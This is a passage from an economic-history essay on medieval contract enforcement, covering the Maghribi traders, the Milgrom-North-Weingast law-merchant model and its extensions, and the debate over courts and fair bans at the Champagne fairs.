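Later work has mostly moved away from the idea of a single closed group. In *Trade and Institutions in the Medieval Mediterranean* (2012), Goldberg describes merchants who depended on reputation and reciprocal services but could also turn to courts and communal institutions. She doubts that they formed a separate Maghribi coalition. This does not contradict the figures in her dissertation, because merchants can rely mainly on informal arrangements without belonging to a closed group.

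To explain how such a group could enforce anything, the law professor Lisa Bernstein's *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (2019) treats the Maghribis as a *small-world network*, in which most people have many ties to those around them and a few have ties to distant clusters. News can then cross the whole network in a few steps, even though most members never deal with one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten ports each have ten traders who all know one another, and that one trader in each port writes to his counterpart in every other port. Two traders in different ports are then at most three letters or conversations apart. This requires only 45 links between ports, compared with 4,500 if every trader wrote to every trader in the other ports.

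In a network like this, a cheat may lose business in several ports without any general decision to exclude him. But the well-connected traders become very important. If Naharay refused to pass on a complaint, or passed on a false one, many others would be misinformed. This helps explain why Abun was so anxious for Naharay to at least read his letters.

### Who decided that an overseas agent had cheated

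Icelandic and Athenian courts gave verdicts that everyone could learn, but the Maghribi letters contain no sign of a judge who kept a public record of cheats. A merchant who thought his overseas agent had robbed him wrote to his friends, who wrote to theirs, and the agent wrote to defend himself. Some readers would believe the merchant and others the agent. By the standard of Hadfield and Weingast's model, this is a poor way to classify conduct.

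Disagreement of this kind weakens a boycott. In the simplified case, if enough merchants believe a guilty man to give him an even chance of a new post each season, the lowest wage that keeps overseas agents honest rises from 1 to 5.5. False accusations also make honesty less attractive. If an honest man has a one in ten chance each season of losing his whole career to a false report, he needs a wage of 1.9 to stay honest.

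A dishonest merchant could exploit that fear by threatening to accuse his overseas agent unless he paid. Edwards and Ogilvie raised this objection in the first version of their paper, and Greif replied that his earlier work had allowed for dishonest merchants and imperfect information. An agent could partly protect himself by sending careful accounts and selling in front of colleagues, but somebody still had to judge between him and the merchant when their stories conflicted.

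Respected members of the community seem to have mediated some disputes. The court record of one partnership that broke up early states that "elders are mediating the situation", and leaders proposed a compromise in the third of Gil's cases. Greif concludes that the court acted here as a mediator that supported the reputation mechanism, rather than as a separate means of enforcement. If he is right, reputation among the Maghribis did not depend only on gossip, because elders or judges could hear both sides of a serious dispute and suggest terms that colleagues would consider fair.

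However, other traders learn less from a compromise than from a verdict. If the elders persuade an overseas agent to pay 5 of the 10 dinars that a merchant claims, other traders can't tell whether he stole 10 and returned only half or stole nothing and paid to end the dispute. They may keep dealing with him, which suits both the agent and the merchant but does little to warn anyone he might cheat next.

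The elders could also act only after someone brought them a dispute, and rumours could spread before then. The man who told Hayyim about the accusation against Abun had heard it in the "court of the Head", the seat of the head of a religious academy, where judges also sat. Greif can't tell whether the man had heard a formal complaint or only gossip. Either way, Hayyim turned against Abun before hearing Abun's side.

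## A model of merchant judges who could not compel payment

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modeled a judge who settled disputes honestly and kept a public record but could not make anyone obey him. They conclude that he can keep traders honest by recording only whether each of them has failed to pay an award. They had the Champagne fairs in mind, but their argument is mathematical and could be sound even if the fairs worked differently. The Maghribis seem to have had no judge who kept a public record.

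### Trade with full information and with none

Each trade in the model is a prisoner's dilemma. If both traders are honest, each gains 1. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheat gains α, which is more than 1, and the victim loses β. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Cheating hurts the victim more than it benefits the cheat, so honest trade produces the largest total.

Traders change partners every round. Suppose at first that they all know what everyone did in the previous round, and that they all follow one rule. A trader is honest unless his new partner broke the rule last round and he himself did not, in which case he cheats his partner. The rule-breaker has to be honest in that round and accept the loss, after which his new partners are honest with him again.

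The paper's first theorem states that this rule is stable, however the traders are paired, if their discount factor δ is high enough:

δ ≥ max[β/(1+β), (α−1)/(1+β)]

The term (α−1)/(1+β) comes from the need to deter cheating. A cheat gains an extra α − 1 now, but in the next round he loses β instead of gaining 1, so he is 1 + β worse off. The term β/(1+β) comes from the need to make him accept his punishment. He could avoid losing β by cheating the man who punishes him, but he would then face punishment again in the following round.

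For the two merchants in the opening example, dividing the payoffs by 3 to fit the model gives α = 5/3 and β = 1/3, so the theorem requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. A discount factor of 0.4 was enough when the victim stopped dealing with the cheat for good. The theorem requires a little more patience because the punishment lasts only one round, but that punishment works even if the cheat never meets his victim again.

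Punishing is profitable here because the punisher cheats someone who has to be honest with him, much as Greif's traders could rob a known cheat. Where punishing means giving up a good trade, Milgrom and colleagues rely instead on the threat that a trader who fails to punish can then be punished himself.

The second theorem covers the opposite extreme, in which two endless lines of traders walk past each other and no one meets the same partner twice. Nobody knows anything about his partner's past, and nothing a trader does can affect his later partners, even indirectly. Cheating therefore has no later consequences for the cheater, so everyone cheats every time. The economist Michihiro Kandori showed that if traders' paths do cross again, strangers can sometimes sustain honest trade without any records, but even a minor disturbance can make it collapse.

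### How the judge's system works

Milgrom and colleagues keep the two endless lines of strangers but add a judge, called the "law merchant". Each round now has six steps.

1. Before trading, each trader can pay Q to ask the judge about his partner. The judge then tells both of them whether either has an unpaid award against him.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who paid for a query can appeal to the judge, at a cost of C.
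4. If the plaintiff was honest and his partner cheated, the judge awards the plaintiff an amount J. Otherwise he awards nothing.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J and may be much more, for instance if he lives far away and most of his wealth is in land. Refusing costs him nothing at the time.
6. The judge permanently records any unpaid award.

In the outcome that Milgrom and colleagues study, every trader with a clean record asks the judge about his partner's record. If both partners have asked and have clean records, they trade honestly. Otherwise each is ready to cheat, so in practice they don't trade. A victim appeals, and the cheat pays unless he already has an unpaid award against him.

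Traders lose nothing by boycotting a man with an unpaid award, whereas those in Hadfield and Weingast's model give something up when they join a boycott. Other traders will shun him whatever he does, so he has no honest trade left to lose and would cheat anyone who dealt with him, which is why they shun him.

A trader who cheats but then pays the damages awarded against him keeps a clean record. The judge's public record therefore shows only who owes unpaid damages, and a trader with a clean record may have cheated many times. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, suggests considering whether other institutions could offer wrongdoers a similar way to clear their names. A record this simple is easy to keep, and its lack of detail may also help enforcement. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) credits Bhaskar and Thomas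 with showing that coarse or limited records can be essential for community enforcement.

### When honest trade is stable

The conditions for this system are easiest to find by starting with the last decision in a round.

Suppose a cheat has lost his case. Paying costs him f(J) once but keeps his record clean. He can then earn 1 − Q in every later round, since honest trade brings him 1 and the query costs Q. Those later earnings are worth (1−Q)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) today, or (1−Q)δ/(1−δ). He pays if f(J) is no larger than this.

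The victim decides earlier whether to appeal. He expects to receive J and has to spend C, so he appeals if J is at least C. Because f rises with the award, this is the same as requiring f(J) to be at least f(C).

Before that, each trader decides whether to be honest. Cheating brings him an extra α − 1 and later costs him f(J), so he is honest if f(J) is at least α − 1. Together, these requirements give the paper's main condition:

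(1−Q)δ/(1−δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α−1, f(C)]

The award must be small enough that the cheat would rather pay it than refuse, yet large enough to deter cheating and to make an appeal worthwhile. If the judge sets it too high, the victim foresees that the cheat will refuse to pay and doesn't appeal, so the cheat pays nothing and his cheating goes unrecorded. These limits also deter a trader who plans to cheat once and then leave, because the future trade he would give up is worth at least as much as his gain.

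The victim's loss β does not appear in the condition because he has already lost that amount by the time he considers an appeal. At that point he cares only whether the award will cover his costs.

#### Why only traders who query can appeal

When the system works, nobody has an unpaid award, so queries never find one. Each trader would be tempted to save the query cost Q and rely on everyone else's queries to keep people honest. If everyone did this, an unpaid award would no longer stop anyone from trading. Cheats would then refuse to pay, victims would stop appealing, and cheating would go unpunished.

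The rule that only a trader who has queried can appeal removes the temptation to skip the query. His partner knows whether he queried and can safely cheat him if he did not. A trader who skips the query saves the fee, Q, but loses a trade worth 1, so he pays as long as Q is no more than 1. His payment buys him the court's protection and also helps protect everyone his partner meets later. The fees also give the judge an income, which he could not get from appeals because no disputes arise when the system works.

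### An example with numbers

Milgrom and colleagues give three sets of values that satisfy their condition. In each, half of what the loser pays never reaches the winner, so the winner receives 1 for every 2 the loser pays.

| Query, Q | Appeal, C | Gain from cheating an honest partner, α | Discount factor, δ | Value of future trade | α − 1 | f(C) | Winner receives, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
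| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 7 | 0.90 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

In the last row, a cheat gains seven times as much as an honest trader, queries use up a third of the honest profit, and an appeal costs three times that profit. But a trader with a clean record earns 2/3 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, those earnings are worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 6 today.

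An honest trader who cheats gains an extra 7 − 1 = 6. An appeal costs the victim 3, so he must receive at least 3, and paying him that much costs the cheat 6. Both sides of the condition therefore equal 6, and only one award works. It costs the cheat 6 and gives the victim 3, which covers the appeal but none of his original loss.

The paper lists the award in this row as 6, which satisfies the condition only if 6 is f(J), the amount the loser gives up. If the winner received 6, the loser would have to give up 12, and he would refuse because his future trade is worth only 6.

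All three rows lie exactly at the limit. If the discount factor in the last row fell from 0.9 to 0.89, future trade would be worth about 5.4, and no award could both deter a cheat and be worth paying. A wider range of awards would work if there were less to gain from cheating. If α were 3 and an appeal cost 1, with everything else as in the last row, any award costing the cheat between 2 and 6 would work.

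The figures show that the system is possible under what looks like strong temptation, but they are not evidence that any real traders faced such values. *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) quotes the economist Oliver Williamson's complaint that the model's users never described which goods and organisations satisfied its condition, or why the system broke down.

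#### What the system costs

When the condition holds, nobody cheats, so nobody pays for an appeal or loses money transferring an award. These costs matter only because the threat of an appeal would not be credible if they were too high. The traders do pay for queries, so each earns 1 − Q a round instead of 1. Milgrom and colleagues argue that any system based on boycotts needs some spending of this kind, and that asking one judge is probably cheaper than tracking down a partner's previous partners. They suggest that states later replaced private judges because traders no longer had to check every partner once officials could seize a debtor's goods.

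### A judge who takes money

So far the model has assumed an honest judge. But because a judge's word can end a career, he could demand a bribe from a trader who has no unpaid debts by threatening to report him as a debtor. The victim may have no way to tell anyone else.

Milgrom and colleagues show that the judge may still have no reason to extort traders. In their extension, he earns a small fee from each query. A trader who has never paid a bribe refuses to pay one, makes no query and sits out the round, because he expects that if he pays once, the judge will extort him in every later round and leave him with nothing. The judge therefore gains nothing from the threat and loses a fee. This deterrent works even though no trader meets the same partner twice, because the judge meets each trader repeatedly.

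It requires more patience than the basic system does. A trader who pays a bribe of B has no future earnings to protect, so he might as well cheat his current partner and keep α − Q − B. If he refuses, he earns nothing this round but keeps his later trade, worth (1−Q)δ/(1−δ). He is certain to refuse even a tiny bribe only if

(1−Q)δ/(1−δ) ≥ α − Q

The basic system required future trade to be worth only α − 1, so all three rows of the table fail the stricter test. In the last row, future trade is worth 6, but a trader would gain 7 − 1/3 = 6⅔ by cheating, before subtracting any bribe. He would therefore pay any bribe below 2/3 and cheat his partner. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.91 would make that row pass.

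This result also assumes that the judge always carries out his threats. If he could back down, the trader might simply call his bluff.

#### When future fees keep the judge honest

A dishonest judge in this extension loses only one round's fee. In *On Modes of Economic Governance* (Dixit, 2001), a private record-keeper who sells information for profit risks much more. If he extorts a second fee from a customer, the customer leaves for good, so he gains one payment but loses the profit from all of that customer's later business.

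If providing the information costs the record-keeper almost nothing, he stays honest when his effective discount factor is above 1/2. Dixit calculates this factor by multiplying the ordinary discount factor by the chances that the record-keeper and the customer will each still be around next time. If the service costs half the fee, the record-keeper has less profit to lose, and the factor has to be at least 2/3. Customers who are only passing through lower the factor, so they should be especially wary of extortion.

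#### Selling a clean record

The judge could instead help a guilty man by hiding an unpaid award against him. Milgrom and colleagues think this is probably the hardest kind of dishonesty to prevent, and they do not solve it. In the last row, a debtor whose record appeared clean could gain 6⅔ by cheating his next partner, after paying for his query. The two partners together pay the judge only 2/3 for their queries, so the debtor could offer him up to ten times what he would honestly earn from the trade.

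Dixit studies a closely related betrayal, in which the record-keeper takes money from one side to let it cheat a customer on the other. His lecture notes, *Economic Governance 2* (Dixit 2007), give simple limits on the fee F that prevent it. In the terms used here, they are

r(α−1) ≤ F ≤ 1 − r(α−1), where r = (1−δ)/δ

If the fee is below the lower limit, the record-keeper is too easy to bribe, because he loses little when the customer he betrayed leaves. If it is above the upper limit, customers profit so little from honest trade that they prefer to cheat.

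Suppose the judge keeps the whole query fee and has no expenses. In the last row of the table, a partner who wants to cheat will pay him up to 6, the extra gain from cheating. At a fee of 1/3, the betrayed customer's future fees are worth only 1/3 × 9 = 3 to the judge, so he takes the bribe. He would refuse it at a fee of 2/3, but customers would then keep only 1/3 a round. Their future trade would be worth 3, less than the extra 6 from cheating, so they would cheat. No fee prevents both bribery and cheating unless the discount factor rises to about 0.92. In the first two rows, a fee of 1/2 just satisfies both limits.

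These calculations assume that a betrayed customer knows what happened. Dixit's fuller model includes some people who always cheat, so a customer who suffers a loss may have met one of them by bad luck. Customers must therefore sometimes leave the record-keeper after a loss even though he may be innocent. If they leave too rarely, he can profit from betraying them, but if they leave too readily, an honest record-keeper loses business. For some values of the model's parameters, no rate of leaving solves both problems.

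### Assumptions about judgments and reports

In the basic model, the judge always discovers who cheated. With the values in the last row of the table, even modest errors would make it impossible to deter cheating. If the judge convicted only nine out of ten cheats, the award would have to cost a convicted cheat 6⅔ to deter him, but the cheat would refuse to pay more than 6.

The judge must also recognise false accusations. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) describes an employer who deals with a series of workers, each of whom can warn the next about her. She pays only because she fears a bad report, so a worker can do nothing and still get paid by threatening to report her. Since the threat is just as effective as if he had worked hard, nobody works. Barron and Guo find that checking the worker's effort usually helps, but checking only whether the employer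 paid usually does not, because a missing payment doesn't show that the worker had earned it. The judge in the 1990 model checks the accuser's conduct too, and gives an award only to a plaintiff who was honest himself.

The danger arose in practice in eBay's early days, when sellers threatened to leave bad reviews for buyers who complained. According to Barron and Guo, a 2016 study by Klein, Lambertz and Stahl found that these threats reduced both sellers' effort and buyers' satisfaction.

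Even truthful victims need a reason to come forward. In *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, Ali and Miller (2020) study buyers and sellers who pass on news by word of mouth and permanently stop dealing with anyone they know has cheated. Suppose Bob learns that several of his trading partners are cheats. He now has fewer future dealings to protect, so Ann would trust him less if she knew. He gains more by hiding the news and cheating her. When both sides can cheat, this kind of ostracism supports no more trade than each pair could manage alone. If buyers must pay before sellers deliver, only sellers can gain by cheating, so buyers have no reason to hide what they know and word of mouth works well.

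The award in the 1990 model gives victims a direct reason to report. Because traders also have an endless supply of partners, exposing one cheat does not noticeably reduce their future business. In a small market it could, so a judge there might have to offer victims more than the cost of an appeal.

### Assumptions about the record

Traders in the model cannot remove an unpaid award from the record, and this restriction is important. In Pei's (2024) *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, players instead choose which evidence of their past conduct to include in their own records. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who can do this and expect to stay long enough cheat almost all the time.

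A record of actions can also be ambiguous in a way that a record of verdicts is not. Someone who sees only that a trader refused to cooperate cannot tell whether he was cheating an honest partner or punishing a cheat. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) assumes a large population in which a few people do not respond sensibly to what others do. In this model, if traders gain more by cheating an honest partner than by cheating a cheat, the only robust outcome is that everyone always cheats, however many of a partner's past actions they can observe. The judge's record avoids this problem because refusing to deal with a debtor does not count as a breach.

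The record must also follow the right person. In the model, every trader has one lasting identity, so a debtor cannot return under a new name with a clean record.

Finally, the model has only one judge and one place to trade. Milgrom and colleagues admit that it does not explain how news of a cheat would travel between trading centres. If a trader in the last row could earn 1/3 a round at a second fair where nobody knew about his unpaid award, losing his place at the first fair would cost him only 1/3 a round, or 3 in all, instead of 6. He would refuse to pay any award that cost him more than 3, so the judge could deter cheating only if α were no higher than 4.

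Several judges could share their records, but Dixit warns that rivals who exchange information about cheats may collude. Competition to become the sole record-keeper gives judges more reason to take bribes, because a judge who expects a rival to replace him soon has fewer future fees to lose.

A court that can compel payment may also weaken the boycott. Masten and Prüfer find that such courts and community enforcement suit different kinds of trade. But they also find that people who can rely on a court become willing to deal with someone who has cheated before. A debtor who can still find trading partners loses less by not paying an award against him.

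## Who enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs

The Champagne fairs were the leading international market in thirteenth-century Europe. Milgrom and colleagues had them in mind when they modelled a judge who could not compel payment. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011), Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the fairs' judges were officials who could imprison debtors. But they could do so only in Champagne, and many debtors lived hundreds of miles away.

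### Six fairs in four towns

Champagne was a county east of Paris. Its counts were formally vassals of the king of France but governed almost independently until 1285. That year Philip IV, who had married the last count's daughter, became king of France, and the county passed to the French crown.

Troyes and Provins each held two fairs a year, and Lagny and Bar-sur-Aube held one each. A fair lasted about six weeks, and after a short break the merchants moved on to the next, so they could trade in Champagne nearly all year. Flemish and French merchants brought cloth and wool. Italians and Provençals brought spices and luxuries, and the Italians also made the fairs a centre for lending and international payments. Buyers often took cloth on short-term credit, so many went home owing money.

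The fairs became internationally important around 1180. None of the four towns had been a great trading centre before, which helped them attract foreigners. In most medieval cities, local merchants had bought privileges that disadvantaged outsiders. Champagne had few powerful local merchants to ask for such privileges, and the counts earned so much from the fairs that they did not need to sell any.

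### The count's judges and their rivals

The counts ran four levels of court. Village mayors judged the villagers. Above them, *prévôts* (54 in 1285) judged commoners, and four *baillis* judged nobles, religious houses and foreign merchants. The highest court, the Jours de Troyes, heard important cases and appeals. During a fair, the prévôt held court in a temporary wooden lodge.

The counts also appointed *fair-wardens*, officials who policed the fairs, witnessed contracts and judged disputes. The earliest record of them, from 1174, concerns a rule about weights and measures that they had to announce at the start of each fair. By the 1220s they held court throughout each fair. They witnessed their first known merchant contract in 1225, using their personal seals, and by 1247 they had an official seal. By the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. According to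 Edwards and Ogilvie, there is some evidence that a creditor could have officials arrest a debtor and sell his goods simply by presenting an unpaid bond.

A merchant who disliked the wardens' decision could appeal to the Jours de Troyes and, after 1285, to the Parlement de Paris, the king's highest court. Several citizens of Châlons went to the Parlement in 1287 because the wardens had ordered their cloth seized. In 1306 a Genoese merchant appealed to it after the wardens refused to make another Italian pay him.

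Merchants could also use town and church courts. A charter of 1252 let foreigners at the Provins fairs take their cases to the mayor, whose town kept the first 20 sols of any fine and passed the rest to the count. Court fees were the towns' only regular income, so the towns had reason to attract foreign litigants. For the first seven days of the autumn fair at Provins, the court of the priory of St Ayoul replaced every other court in the town. It was known for quick judgments and low fees, and it usually sat until midnight on its last day to get through the cases. At Lagny, an abbey judged disputes during the three days of cloth sales. Church courts could also reach a debtor who had left Champagne, because he risked excommunication if he still refused to pay.

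Edwards and Ogilvie argue that competition encouraged all these courts to treat foreigners fairly. That is plausible, but the courts were less independent of one another than it suggests. The count appointed the mayors and aldermen, one of his baillis sat in the priory's court, and at times the same man was both mayor and fair-warden. The one foreigner they identify in a town court, a Florentine, appeared before the mayor of Provins in 1278 to acknowledge a payment to him and his partners, not to sue anyone. The quarrels between the towns and the count's officials over who could hear merchants' cases are better evidence that foreigners used the town courts, since neither side would have bothered otherwise.

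### Debtors who had already left

The 1990 paper describes merchants who developed their own law without help from a state, and judges who were merchants themselves. Edwards and Ogilvie reply, with detailed evidence, that the fairs had no private judges. They accept that reputation probably played some part, as it does in every economy. Economists have often used Champagne as their main example of long-distance trade flourishing without public force, but it cannot serve as one if Edwards and Ogilvie are right about the courts.

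This criticism weakens the history more than the model. Milgrom and colleagues accepted that a judge might be a local official, that the local lord could appoint him, and that the fairs imprisoned cheats. They wanted to explain how the fairs dealt with merchants who had already left. If a buyer discovered after the fair that his cloth was poor, or if a debtor failed to pay on the agreed date, nobody in Champagne could seize the offender's goods. They thought the fairs solved this problem by refusing entry to any merchant with an unpaid judgment against him, so that nobody inside had to ask about a stranger's record.

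According to Edwards and Ogilvie, a debtor who left the fairs without paying in the years before 1260 could escape the courts only by never returning. He therefore paid if his future trade there was worth more to him than the debt. The loser of a lawsuit in the model makes the same comparison, but the penalty there depends on other traders looking up his record and refusing to deal with him. In Champagne, a debtor stayed away because officials could arrest him, so a weaver from Ypres could sell to anyone he met at the fairs without weakening the penalty for cheats. The fairs needed hardly any community enforcement because one ruler controlled a market that merchants from all over Europe wanted to attend.

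### How a fair ban worked

The counts also used access to the fairs to put pressure on people outside Champagne. They had always tried to protect merchants on the road. When a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins in 1148, Count Thibault II demanded compensation from the regent of France and complained that such attacks would mean "the ruin of my fairs". After another robbery the next year, he offered to help the regent march against the culprit.

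The count of Champagne could hardly have sent an army to Italy, but he could threaten to shut merchants out of the fairs. In 1242–43, men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed some Italian merchants travelling to the fairs. The count wrote to the city's authorities, threatening to ban all of Piacenza's merchants from the fairs unless the victims received compensation. In 1283–85, a toll-keeper in Artois, in northern France, imprisoned a merchant from Ypres who was on his way to Champagne, and the fair-wardens threatened to close the fairs to everyone from Artois. Edwards and Ogilvie do not report whether either threat worked.

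Both of these cases concerned attacks on travellers. From about 1260, the wardens used the same threat to collect ordinary debts. A *fair ban* excluded a debtor, or everyone from his town, from the fairs. The wardens could ban a town only after a long correspondence.

1. The creditor asked the wardens to write to the authorities wherever the debtor was now living. The letter asked them to seize his goods or send him back to Champagne.
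2. If they did nothing, the wardens wrote again.
3. After at least three letters, the wardens could threaten to exclude the town's merchants and to take their goods, or arrest them, for the debt.
4. The town could send someone to explain why it was unable to make the debtor pay. It could also appeal to the Jours de Troyes or, later, to the Parlement de Paris.

Many authorities stalled the wardens, and London did so for seven years, from 1293 to 1300. Venice told them that the debtor had left town, and Florence once replied that it was too busy. In 1277 the Parlement de Paris imprisoned the wardens for exceeding their authority by summoning one of the king's baillis. A ban did not always keep merchants out of the fairs either, since merchants from Cahors attended in 1264 despite one.

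Still, creditors paid the wardens to send these letters, so they must have hoped to recover something. Milan appealed to the Parlement against a fair ban in 1296, so its merchants probably could not ignore the ban. In 1302 the bishop of Paris paid some firms from Piacenza to drop a ban they had requested against his subjects.

#### What a ban said about a town

A ban publicly classified a town's authorities rather than its merchants. A ban on Milan meant that Milan's authorities had failed to make somebody pay a debt from the fairs. Other traders could learn very little from it about whether a particular Milanese merchant was honest. They did not need to know, because officials enforced the ban by seizing the goods of anyone from Milan who came to the fairs.

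Outside Champagne the wardens had no such power and relied on the self-interest of other people. An honest wool buyer from Milan lost his trade because of a ban on his city, so he had a reason to complain to its government, which could then use its own officers against the debtor. Private people could also start and stop the process. In 1297 the Ricciardi firm of Lucca could attend the fairs despite a ban on its city, because the captain of the Italian merchants there had arranged a settlement with the firm's creditors from Ypres.

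A dispute of 1299–1300 shows how such a classification could go wrong. The wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who supposedly owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's side and decided that he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban the merchants of London, and no higher court had authority over both the wardens and the mayor. If the mayor was right, London's merchants risked losing their trade because he had protected an innocent man.

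### Greif's theory of collective reprisals

A ban on a whole town is a form of *collective reprisal*, which means seizing a debtor's fellow townsmen or their goods to make his town pay or do justice. Greif, who proposed the Maghribi coalition theory, thinks that reprisals made much of medieval Europe's long-distance trade possible. *The Birth of Impersonal Exchange* (Greif 2006) asks how a merchant could safely deal with someone he never expected to meet again, whose past he did not know, and whose later partners he could not warn.

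Greif (2002) proposes in *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* that a "community responsibility system" enforced contracts at the fairs. Suppose a merchant from Siena owes 100 livres to a man from Ypres and goes home without paying. Siena's court favours its own citizens and would like to protect him. But if it does, the court in Ypres will take 100 livres' worth of goods from other Sienese merchants in Ypres. The debtor then keeps 100 livres but other Sienese lose 100, so the city gains nothing.

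Siena can avoid this only by giving up its trade with Ypres. If that trade brings in 20 livres a year and Siena's discount factor is 0.9, the trade of all later years is worth 180 livres today, so Siena does better to make the debtor pay the 100 livres he owes. If the trade brings in only 10 livres a year, it is worth 90 livres, so Siena will protect the debtor and stop trading with Ypres.

A city court thus treats foreigners fairly to protect its own merchants. The man from Ypres only has to know that his customer really comes from Siena and that Siena wants to keep trading with Ypres. The customer's age or plans to retire do not matter, because the city will still be there. Greif's draft chapters, *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, argue that the system had weakened itself by the late thirteenth century. The trade it encouraged made towns larger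 and more varied, and their inhabitants became less willing or able to answer for one another.

Greif uses the Champagne fairs as a leading example. He claims that the fair authorities gave up their legal rights over visitors, who answered instead to a consul from their own city. He also claims that the threat of excluding a debtor's compatriots from the fairs made his city's court act.

Edwards and Ogilvie reject both claims. The first known consul at the fairs, a Sienese, dates from 1246, more than sixty years after Italians started coming. Only Italians and Provençals ever had consuls who could judge cases, and these consuls dealt with disputes within their own group. The Flemish, who were among the most important visitors, had none. In 1245 the count exempted some southern merchants at one of the Provins fairs from the wardens and the bailli, but he put them under his personal jurisdiction.

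The merchants' communities did not carry out the reprisals. The counts guaranteed visitors that only the wardens could take reprisals against them at the fairs. In the London case, the wardens threatened the city whose court had refused to help, although the debtor was a Florentine. The dates are an even bigger problem for Greif's account. Edwards and Ogilvie find only two mentions of fair bans before 1260: the threat against Piacenza and a condition of a 1221 loan to the countess of Flanders. By 1260 the fairs had dominated European trade for about eighty years, so bans on towns cannot explain how the fairs became successful.

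This is a convincing case against Champagne as an example of communities policing each other, but it does less to weaken Greif's reasoning about incentives. A city that stands to lose its trade has a reason to make a debtor pay, whether the threat comes from a count's official or a foreign city council. Some of Edwards and Ogilvie's own examples resemble what Greif's theory describes. In 1292 some Florentines recovered a debt from the fairs from a Venetian by getting their city to press the court in Venice. Merchants sometimes asked their home governments to take reprisals against a debtor's compatriots there. Greif's wider argument relies on records from Florence and England, so the history of the fairs cannot settle it.

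### Royal leverage and market power

Sgard (2015), in *Global economic governance during the middle ages*, gives a different reason to doubt that Greif's model fits Champagne. In the example above, Siena and Ypres each have merchants whom the other could seize, so each has to be careful. Champagne had no substantial merchant community of its own, so if the wardens banned the Sienese, Siena could do little to Champagne's merchants in return.

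Sgard argues that the threat of reprisals worked because of the French king's political leverage and the fairs' market power. Suppose the 20 livres a year in the same example come from the fairs. If Siena's merchants could earn nothing elsewhere, a ban would still cost the city 180, so it would collect the debt of 100. If they could earn 15 a year in Bruges instead, the ban would cost only 45, so Siena would let the debtor keep the money. The wardens could therefore demand much less once the fairs had a serious competitor.

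The king's leverage can only be part of the explanation, because the counts were already threatening foreign cities decades before Champagne came under his rule in 1285. Market power better explains the earlier threats. It may also explain some of the later refusals, though Florence and Malines, in Brabant, were making excuses in the 1270s, when the fairs were doing well.

Sgard also takes insolvency, rather than deliberate cheating, as the typical reason for a broken contract. A merchant whose ships have sunk cannot pay his debts, however much he wants to return to the fairs. His creditors need somebody to find out what he still owns, some of which may be in another city, and divide it among them. A boycott does not help with that, but courts that correspond with one another might.

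The ban was effective because the rulers of the fairs had one-sided power over the merchants, but the rulers could also use that power to extort money from them. In Sgard's view, the merchants had to bargain with the rulers for guarantees against extortion.

### The collapse after 1296

The decline of the fairs is a test of how much those guarantees were worth. Edwards and Ogilvie use tax receipts from five of the six fairs, in *livres tournois*, a French unit of account.

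| Date | Tax yield of five fairs (livres) |
|---|---|
| About 1275 | 5,800 |
| An unknown year before new taxes in 1292–96 | 4,360–4,860 |
| 1296 | 8,383 |
| 1298–99 | 3,320 |
| About 1310 | 1,760 |
| 1340–41 | 1,152 |

Receipts fell by 60 percent between 1296 and 1298–99. In between, Flanders had allied with England against France. On 2 January 1297, as the Lagny fair opened, royal officials arrested all the Flemish merchants and sold their goods for the king's benefit. The Flemish stayed away from the other five fairs that year, so the crown confiscated the goods they had contracted to buy, the letters of credit payable to them, and the halls and hostels they owned in the fair towns. These seizures left some of them unable to make the payments they had promised, and officials then imposed fair bans on them for not paying.

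Philip IV arrested Italian merchants in France in 1291 and released them only when they agreed to pay large sums. The crown demanded further payments five times between 1292 and 1311. In 1303 Philip prohibited the export of wool and undyed cloth, which the Italians had been coming to France to buy.

#### How good is the evidence?

The 1296 figure may exaggerate the fall in receipts, because new taxes came in between 1292 and 1296 and part of that year's record yield could reflect higher rates rather than more trade. Another historian's figures would lower the 1296 total to about 6,660 livres. Even then, receipts would have halved by 1298–99, when they were also a quarter to a third lower than in the undated year before the new taxes.

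Traffic through a toll station on Lake Geneva, on one of the main routes from Italy, suggests that trouble began before the arrests of 1297. An average of 17.2 bales a day passed through in 1286, but only 11.6 a day over the 1,022 days after 30 November 1294. About three-quarters of those days came before January 1297. If traffic had stayed at its 1286 level until the arrests, about 13,100 bales would have passed by then, more than the roughly 11,900 that passed in the whole period. Some of the Italian trade must therefore have declined before the arrests. This agrees with Edwards and Ogilvie's general argument, since the king was already putting pressure on the Italians, but it makes the arrests look less like a single turning point.

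The historian Robert-Henri Bautier dated the decline of the trade in goods to about 1260, long before the war. He relied on two documents, from 1262 and 1320, that show Italians buying cloth in the textile towns rather than at the fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that the Flemish were boycotting the fairs in 1262 because of a dispute with a customs collector, and that the Italians still took their cloth to Champagne that year before sending it to Italy. Records from Genoa and Marseille also indicate that trade with the fairs grew after 1250.

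Bautier also thought Flemish cloth was too small a share of sales for the war to have mattered much. He estimated that Flemish cloth made up 20 percent of what one Sienese firm bought at the fairs in 1294. Edwards and Ogilvie raise this to 40 percent because Bautier had left out three towns that were still Flemish at the time, but both figures cover only that one firm.

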